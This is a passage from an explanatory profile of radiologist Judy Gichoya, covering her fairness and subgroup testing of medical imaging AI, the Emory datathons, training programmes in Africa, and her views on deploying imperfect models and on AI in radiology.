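Yang, Zhang and colleagues, including Gichoya, found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Nature Medicine, 2024) that models for diagnosing disease did use demographic shortcuts. Developers could correct for this and make a model fair on the kind of data it was trained on, but it often did not stay fair when used at another hospital. A hospital therefore can't rely on a developer's fairness test and has to check the model on its own patients.

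### Testing a commercial product

Subgroup analysis checks a model's performance separately for different kinds of patients, images or settings. Gichoya told Brown (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, that a model can be accurate overall but perform poorly for some groups, such as emergency patients.

Her lab did this with INSIGHT DBT, a breast-screening model from the South Korean company Lunit that the FDA cleared in 2023. The model reads digital breast tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that produces a three-dimensional image. Nature Communications published the study in March 2026, but the figures below are from the 2025 preprint by Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*. Three of the 13 authors worked for Lunit.

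The model had been trained mostly on data from White women, and only 4% of the patients in that data were Black. EMBED was a demanding test because 46% of the exams were from Black women. The researchers ran the model on screening exams from 59,358 women and compared its scores with what doctors later found. Screening had detected a cancer in 1,368 exams and none in 161,976.

The overall AUC was 0.91, close to the 0.93 in Lunit's FDA study. At Lunit's cut-off for the product, the model flagged 73% of the cancers, compared with 86% in the FDA study. It also raised false alarms in fewer healthy exams (7%, compared with 16%), which partly offsets the lower detection rate. Most alarms were still false because cancer is rare in screening. Of the about 12,500 exams the model flagged, 1,002 had cancer.

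Race, ethnicity and age made no significant difference. This is a good result for Black women, who had 653 of the cancers. It means less for Hispanic women, who had only 27. The weak points were medical:

| Exams | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.91 |
| Dense breasts | 0.90 |
| Non-invasive cancers | 0.85 |
| Calcium specks | 0.80 |

Calcium specks were present in 46% of the exams with cancer, so this is not a rare problem. The specks can be harder to see on tomosynthesis than on an ordinary mammogram, which may partly explain the weakness. A radiologist who knows about it can look more carefully for specks, even when the score is low.

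The design favours the radiologists because it counts only cancers they had caught. Brown-Mulry and colleagues looked separately at 105 exams that radiologists had read as normal in women who were found to have cancer within a year. The model flagged 33 of these exams, so it could help radiologists find some cancers they would otherwise miss, although the study did not test how they would work with it.

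In a November 2025 commentary, *Are AI Models Using Shortcuts to Detect Breast Cancer Risk?*, Gichoya and Trivedi turned to risk models, which estimate a woman's chance of developing cancer in the coming years, often from a mammogram that looks normal. Shortcuts are especially hard to catch in these models because there may be no tumour in the image to compare with whatever the model is responding to.

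### The NIH award

Gichoya also leads "Multimodal, Multi-scale Framework for Ethical AI Model Development", a project funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Multimodal models combine different kinds of data, such as scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. ScienceDex, a website that republishes NIH award data, names her as the contact investigator and lists $1.4 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Judging by the award number, this sum is a supplement to an existing award.

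NIH's website only partly supports this. Its *Advancing Health Research through Multimodal AI* describes what is probably the same programme, which requires researchers to consider ethics at every stage, from choosing the data to using the model. It lists Emory as a lead institution, with Stanford University and Mayo Clinic Arizona as partners, but doesn't name the investigators or their projects.

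## What are her roles in teaching, journals and professional societies, and what does she argue for?

Besides her research, Gichoya edits for a journal, helps govern an imaging society and runs courses on AI in health care. Her biographies rarely give start or end dates for her roles, so some of those listed may no longer be current.

| Role | Dates in the sources | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
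| Associate editor, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* | March and May 2026 | Current |
| Director of that journal's trainee editorial board | February 2022 to May 2026 | Current |
| Board member, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) | Second term, July 2025 to June 2028 | Current |
| Director, machine learning elective for Emory medical students | May 2026 | Current |
| Editorial board, *NEJM AI* | 2023 | Unclear |
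| Advisory group, Emory's AI.Humanity initiative | 2023 | Unclear |
| Two RSNA committees | February 2022 | Unclear |
| DATA Scholar, NIH | January 2022 to 2023 | Probably over |

### Journals and societies

Gichoya directs the trainee editorial board of *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, an RSNA journal. The trainee board gives people early in their careers practice at editorial board work. According to RSNA's *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence Editorial Board*, board members review manuscripts and write detailed comments for the editor and the authors. The list includes more than 30 trainees, who live in nine countries, including Zimbabwe. Two of them, Keno Bressem and Mana Moassefi, were among Gichoya's co-authors on a paper in the journal in March 2026.

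In 2023, Emory University School of Medicine listed her on the editorial board of *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but her 2026 biographies don't mention this role. She was a guest on the journal's podcast in November 2023, in the episode *Examining Open-Source Frameworks and AI in Medicine*. She also co-wrote TRIPOD-LLM (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), a guideline on what researchers should report when they study large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

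She was a fellow of SIIM by August 2024, when Endovascular Today printed FSIIM after her name. SIIM lists her as an at-large board member. If her first term also lasted three years, she joined the board in 2022.

In February 2022, RSNA named her as a member of its Committee on International Radiology Education and of a subcommittee on common data elements that it ran with the American College of Radiology. A common data element is a standard question with a defined set of answers, used in radiology reports. It is much like a question in the OpenMRS concept dictionary.

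### "Village mentoring" and "hive learning"

Gichoya describes her teaching as "village mentoring" and "hive learning". Both phrases come from MIT Critical Data, a research network founded by Leo Anthony Celi. In *Village mentoring and hive learning*, Cosgriff, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) contrast this approach with the usual research group, in which trainees work under one principal investigator, specialise narrowly and compete for grants until they can lead their own groups. In the "village", a person can be both a mentor and a student. For example, a lung specialist might teach data scientists about mechanical ventilation, then take a statistics session from one of them.

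In hive learning, people from different fields learn by working on a problem together. AuntMinnie's *Minnies 2021 winners show COVID-19's long shadow* (2021) treats the two phrases as the same idea. In *DSI – Africa*, a set of slides with notes, Gichoya (2022) planned a wider "hive" for African students that would also include schoolteachers and local community members.

Gichoya co-authored the 2021 paper and answered some of its questions. Credit is hard to share in large teams, because academics need to be the first or last author on papers and each paper has only one of each. She suggested dividing a project into parts that can each become a paper, so that more people get a turn. She also said that members introduce newcomers to their own contacts, which saves time building trust. But she warned that doctors who can't program may feel intimidated on technical projects, so somebody has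 to manage the work and recognise what each person brings.

Gichoya told Endovascular Today that she rewards collaboration rather than competition, and that her students often correct her work. Winship Cancer Institute says she has mentored more than 60 students, many of whom now have academic or industry jobs. This is a good record, but it doesn't show that the village approach to mentoring works better than ordinary supervision, because Cosgriff and colleagues described their own network and did not compare it with anything else.

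### The Emory datathons

In August 2023, Gichoya's lab and Morehouse School of Medicine held a datathon on bias in health AI. A datathon is a short event at which teams use real data to answer a question. *Innovating Challenges and Experiences in Emory Health AI Bias Datathon* (Paddo, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025), which Gichoya wrote with four others, describes how the datathon worked.

There were 17 mentors and 112 registered participants, most of whom were computer or data scientists. When people registered, the organisers asked about their achievements, failures and hobbies, classed the answers as positive, negative or neutral, and put a mixture in each team. The paper has no information on whether this helped. Participants could switch teams and choose a different dataset.

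After a day of introductions, the 13 teams had about a day and a half to work. They used EMBED and the lab's knee, chest X-ray and intensive-care datasets. Some looked for bias in imaging models or in the intensive-care data, and others tested ChatGPT on health questions. Each team presented its findings on the third day, and a symposium and prizes followed on the fourth.

Thirty-five people answered a survey afterwards. Of these, 97% said they were very likely to recommend the event to colleagues, 89% valued working with people from other fields, and 54% strongly agreed that they felt more inspired to work on problems in health care. The people who replied enjoyed the event, but it's unclear what participants learned, because fewer than a third of those registered replied and nobody tested participants' knowledge before and after. Paddo and colleagues also leave out what the teams discovered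 about bias.

The organisers concluded that some participants needed more preparation in programming, AI and health care, and planned a summer school. Emory University (2024) advertised one for 19–22 August 2024, just before that year's datathon. The programme on the Emory HITI Lab website includes a class on statistics for machine learning, which used a national dataset of hospital stays, and another by Gichoya on a patient's path through the imaging system. According to Emory University's *Health AI Datathon 2025* (2025), the next event, whose title no longer included the word "bias", ran from 17 to 24 August and was open to all.

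In May 2026 Georgia Tech announced a talk by Gichoya on "four years" of datathons. Besides the events of 2023, 2024 and 2025, she may have been counting an earlier one or the 2026 event.

Paddo and colleagues wrote that they were applying for grants to pay for the summer school. Gichoya now leads an NIH education grant that may be one of them. It funds a course on medical images and other health data, built around hive learning and datathons and intended for institutions with few resources. ScienceDex lists $729,600 for the grant in the 2026 fiscal year.

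### Training interventional radiologists in East Africa

Gichoya told AuntMinnie that she chose interventional radiology because it would let her do the most good when she returned to Africa. She has stayed at Emory but teaches for Road2IR, which BackTable's *Dr. Judy Gichoya* describes as an international consortium that aims to widen access to interventional radiology in East Africa and beyond.

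Road2IR runs a two-year fellowship in Tanzania for doctors trained in radiology. Volunteers travel there to lecture and teach procedures. The first three fellows graduated in December 2021 to work in Tanzania and Rwanda, and seven more were due to finish in 2022. Gichoya told RSNA that teaching them was the most fulfilling part of her career. Three specialists are few for two countries, but graduates can train others without waiting for a visitor from abroad.

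### Data science for health in Africa

Gichoya worked with DS-I Africa, an NIH programme that funds data science for health in Africa, as a scholar in NIH's *Data and Technology Advancement (DATA) National Service Scholar Program*. The scholar program recruits experienced data scientists and engineers to work on difficult biomedical problems. Scholars stay for up to two years (NIH, 2024). Gichoya had begun by January 2022, so her term had probably ended by early 2024.

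In her slides from that January, she connected the job to her years with OpenMRS. She had seen African clinics struggle with unreliable connections and with separate records for programmes that treated the same family. For example, a programme to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies might have no link to the records of the babies' later check-ups. She expected the same problems to matter as DS-I Africa grew. Its first four calls for proposals had drawn 110 applications representing 28 countries.

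She returned to the subject in April 2026 as third of ten authors of a *Nature Communications* review. Panji, Ras and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing potential*, asked whether Africa was ready to use data science for health. They found progress, but very unevenly spread:

- African institutions offered 122 degree programmes related to data science. Southern Africa had 59 of them and Central Africa had one.
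- Only three of 128 data repositories with a recognised certificate of trustworthiness were in Africa.
- In a survey of research computing, none of the 36 people who answered in full used high-performance computing in the cloud. They reported slow internet, power cuts and too little storage.
- About 39 of 55 countries had data protection laws, which protect patients but also make it harder for researchers to share records across borders.

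The main weakness is funding, most of which comes from abroad, especially from NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust. Funding for H3Africa, a $176 million genetics programme, has ended, and DS-I Africa's was expected to end soon. The paper's 16 recommendations include national data centres, training for IT staff and competitively paid careers for data scientists. The hospitals in Uganda that relied on research grants to pay their OpenMRS data managers had the same problem on a smaller scale.

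The authors say their review is not exhaustive. They don't rank or cost the recommendations, so a government with a small budget would not know where to start. They also warn that partnerships with richer countries can keep African researchers dependent on outside money, and that trained people leave. Gichoya herself left, but she told RSNA that her position at Emory had let her give back to Africa in ways she otherwise could not.

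### Honours

The National Academy of Medicine chose Gichoya as one of ten Emerging Leaders in Health and Medicine Scholars in 2023. The health news outlet STAT put her on its 2024 Status List of 50 influential people in the life sciences. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, named her Most Influential Radiology Researcher in 2021. Several biographies date this award to 2022, but Science and Medicine Group's *AuntMinnie.com Announces the 2022 Minnies Awards Honoring Excellence in Radiology* (2022) lists Martin Pomper as that year's winner.

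### Will AI replace radiologists?

In February 2022, Gichoya told RSNA that AI would not replace radiologists. She thought the more immediate threat came from investors buying up radiology practices.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressed the best-known opposing view in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Gichoya was a resident at the time. She told AuntMinnie that medical students were avoiding radiology for fear of losing their jobs to AI, and that she saw it as her role "to do a lot of advocacy". She organised clubs where doctors and programmers could learn from each other. Her statement to RSNA was therefore partly a message to students, though she did not give RSNA any reasons for it.

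In the "Phronesis" paper, she argued that radiologists use information that is not in the image. When her lab tested Lunit's breast-screening model, the model missed more than a quarter of the cancers that radiologists had caught. But this is one product that does one task, so the result is weak evidence about newer, more general systems.

The prediction is also hard to test because it has no date and no definition of "replace". Hospitals could keep the radiologists they have and hire fewer new ones. Interventional radiologists have some extra protection because someone still has to insert the tube into the artery. In 2024 Gichoya called AI "an amplifier" for her specialty. She wanted it to search patients' charts and explain procedures to patients who don't speak English.

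Winship Cancer Institute lists two relevant papers of hers from early 2026: *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, written with Shirangi and Pittinsky, and *Agentic AI in Radiology*, written with Khosravi and colleagues. Agentic AI can plan and carry out a task in several steps with little instruction. Judging by their titles, both papers are about how AI will fit into radiologists' work, which is consistent with what she said in 2022. Her 2022 claim has become harder to defend, though, because a system that could look up a patient's history, compare old scans and draft a report would do much more of the job than the models of 2018 could.

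### Can a hospital use a model that isn't fair?

Gichoya thinks a hospital can ethically use a model that is less than perfectly fair, provided that people know about the problem, watch for harm and try to correct it. She considers the search for a perfect model impractical. In October 2025 she told Brown about an HIV-prevention model that improved outcomes for men but not for women. "I would still deploy it because it saves lives," she said, but she would also find out why women were not benefiting and look for ways to help them.

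Others want developers to deal with bias first. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a national survey of 941 academic physicians, cites several articles that take this position, and 62% of its respondents worried that AI would copy human biases. The paper also describes a well-known case that Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered, in which an algorithm chose patients for extra care using the cost of their past care as a measure of illness. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and so were less likely to get the help they needed.

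In Gichoya's example, men gain and women are no worse off, so withholding the model would lead to deaths among men without helping any women. Her argument is strong in such cases, but it does not carry over to Obermeyer's example, where the algorithm was dividing up a limited service and a place given to one patient was not available to another. Even the HIV model could harm women if a clinic moved staff or money towards the men it identified.

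Her safeguards also depend on how people use the model. She warned Brown about automation bias, in which clinicians trust the computer too readily, and alert fatigue, in which they ignore it because it warns them too often. If either is common, having a doctor check every result is a weaker safeguard. She did not say how long a hospital should keep using the model if it still didn't help women. But requiring fairness before use would not be enough either, because a model can stop being fair when another hospital uses it, as she, Yang and colleagues showed in 2024.

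### One model or many?

On Cook Medical's podcast in late 2025, Gichoya described three stages of AI development. At first, researchers gave a model both the data and the task, such as CT scans to check for stroke. With a foundation model, they supply a huge amount of data and choose the task later. With an agentic system, the user states only the goal, and the system works out which data it needs and what to do.

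She said that companies hope for one model that does everything because it would lock customers into their products, but in her experience "there's no one size that fits all" and users still need several. Differences between hospitals help to explain why. She told Endovascular Today that the three hospitals where she had trained or worked treated the same liver cancer differently. Two mostly used radioactive beads, while the third blocked the tumour's blood supply while delivering chemotherapy and then destroyed the remaining tissue. A model trained on one hospital's records would learn that hospital's treatment preferences as well as general medical knowledge.

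On the podcast, she also described the opposing view, that AI is moving towards general intelligence and one system could eventually do what a specialist such as Kaufman does, without getting tired. Differences between hospitals don't rule this out, because a general model could take a hospital's usual practice into account if given a description of it. Agentic systems also complicate the question, because a user may deal with a single program that calls on several specialised models. Gichoya based her own view on using the models available in 2025 and gave no measurements, so new models could overturn it sooner than any of her other positions.

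She was also concerned about who controls the technology. Foundation models need so much data and computing power that only a few places can build them, and everyone else depends on what those places release. She sees openly available language models as a partial remedy, since they let people outside the big companies find out what the technology can do.

### Clinical practice as an anchor

Gichoya still treats patients, and told Kaufman that this keeps her research focused on real problems. She learned to put care first from Joe Mamlin, the physician who led AMPATH's HIV care in Eldoret. Without that principle, she said, researchers can easily build technology for "a problem that doesn't exist". She added that most physicians in her position eventually stop practising and that she probably will too.

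She went further and said she did not believe technology affects patients' lives. She challenged Kaufman to name one system without which a particular patient would have died. About two months earlier, though, she had told Brown that the HIV model "saves lives". The trial of printed summaries in Eldoret also counts against the strong version of her claim, although a change in what health workers do does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. She called her remark "a little bit of an oxymoron" and then said technology could transform care if people used it to study old problems again.

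As an example, she said that cancer screening finds only 14% of all cancers, and called this "a bad test". The figure is a poor guide to how well mammography works, since many types of cancer have no routine screening test. She made a better case with cancer registries, which governments use to set policy but which run about two years behind. Her team's work on EMBED now helps support Emory's registry.

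Besides seeing patients themselves, researchers can keep their work useful by collaborating with clinicians. MIT Critical Data pairs data scientists with practising clinicians, so that no one person has to do both jobs. Gichoya also relies on colleagues to keep her research useful. She told Kaufman that she spends time with Janice Newsome, another interventional radiologist at Emory, who for years would respond to a new idea by asking her, "why should we care about this?"
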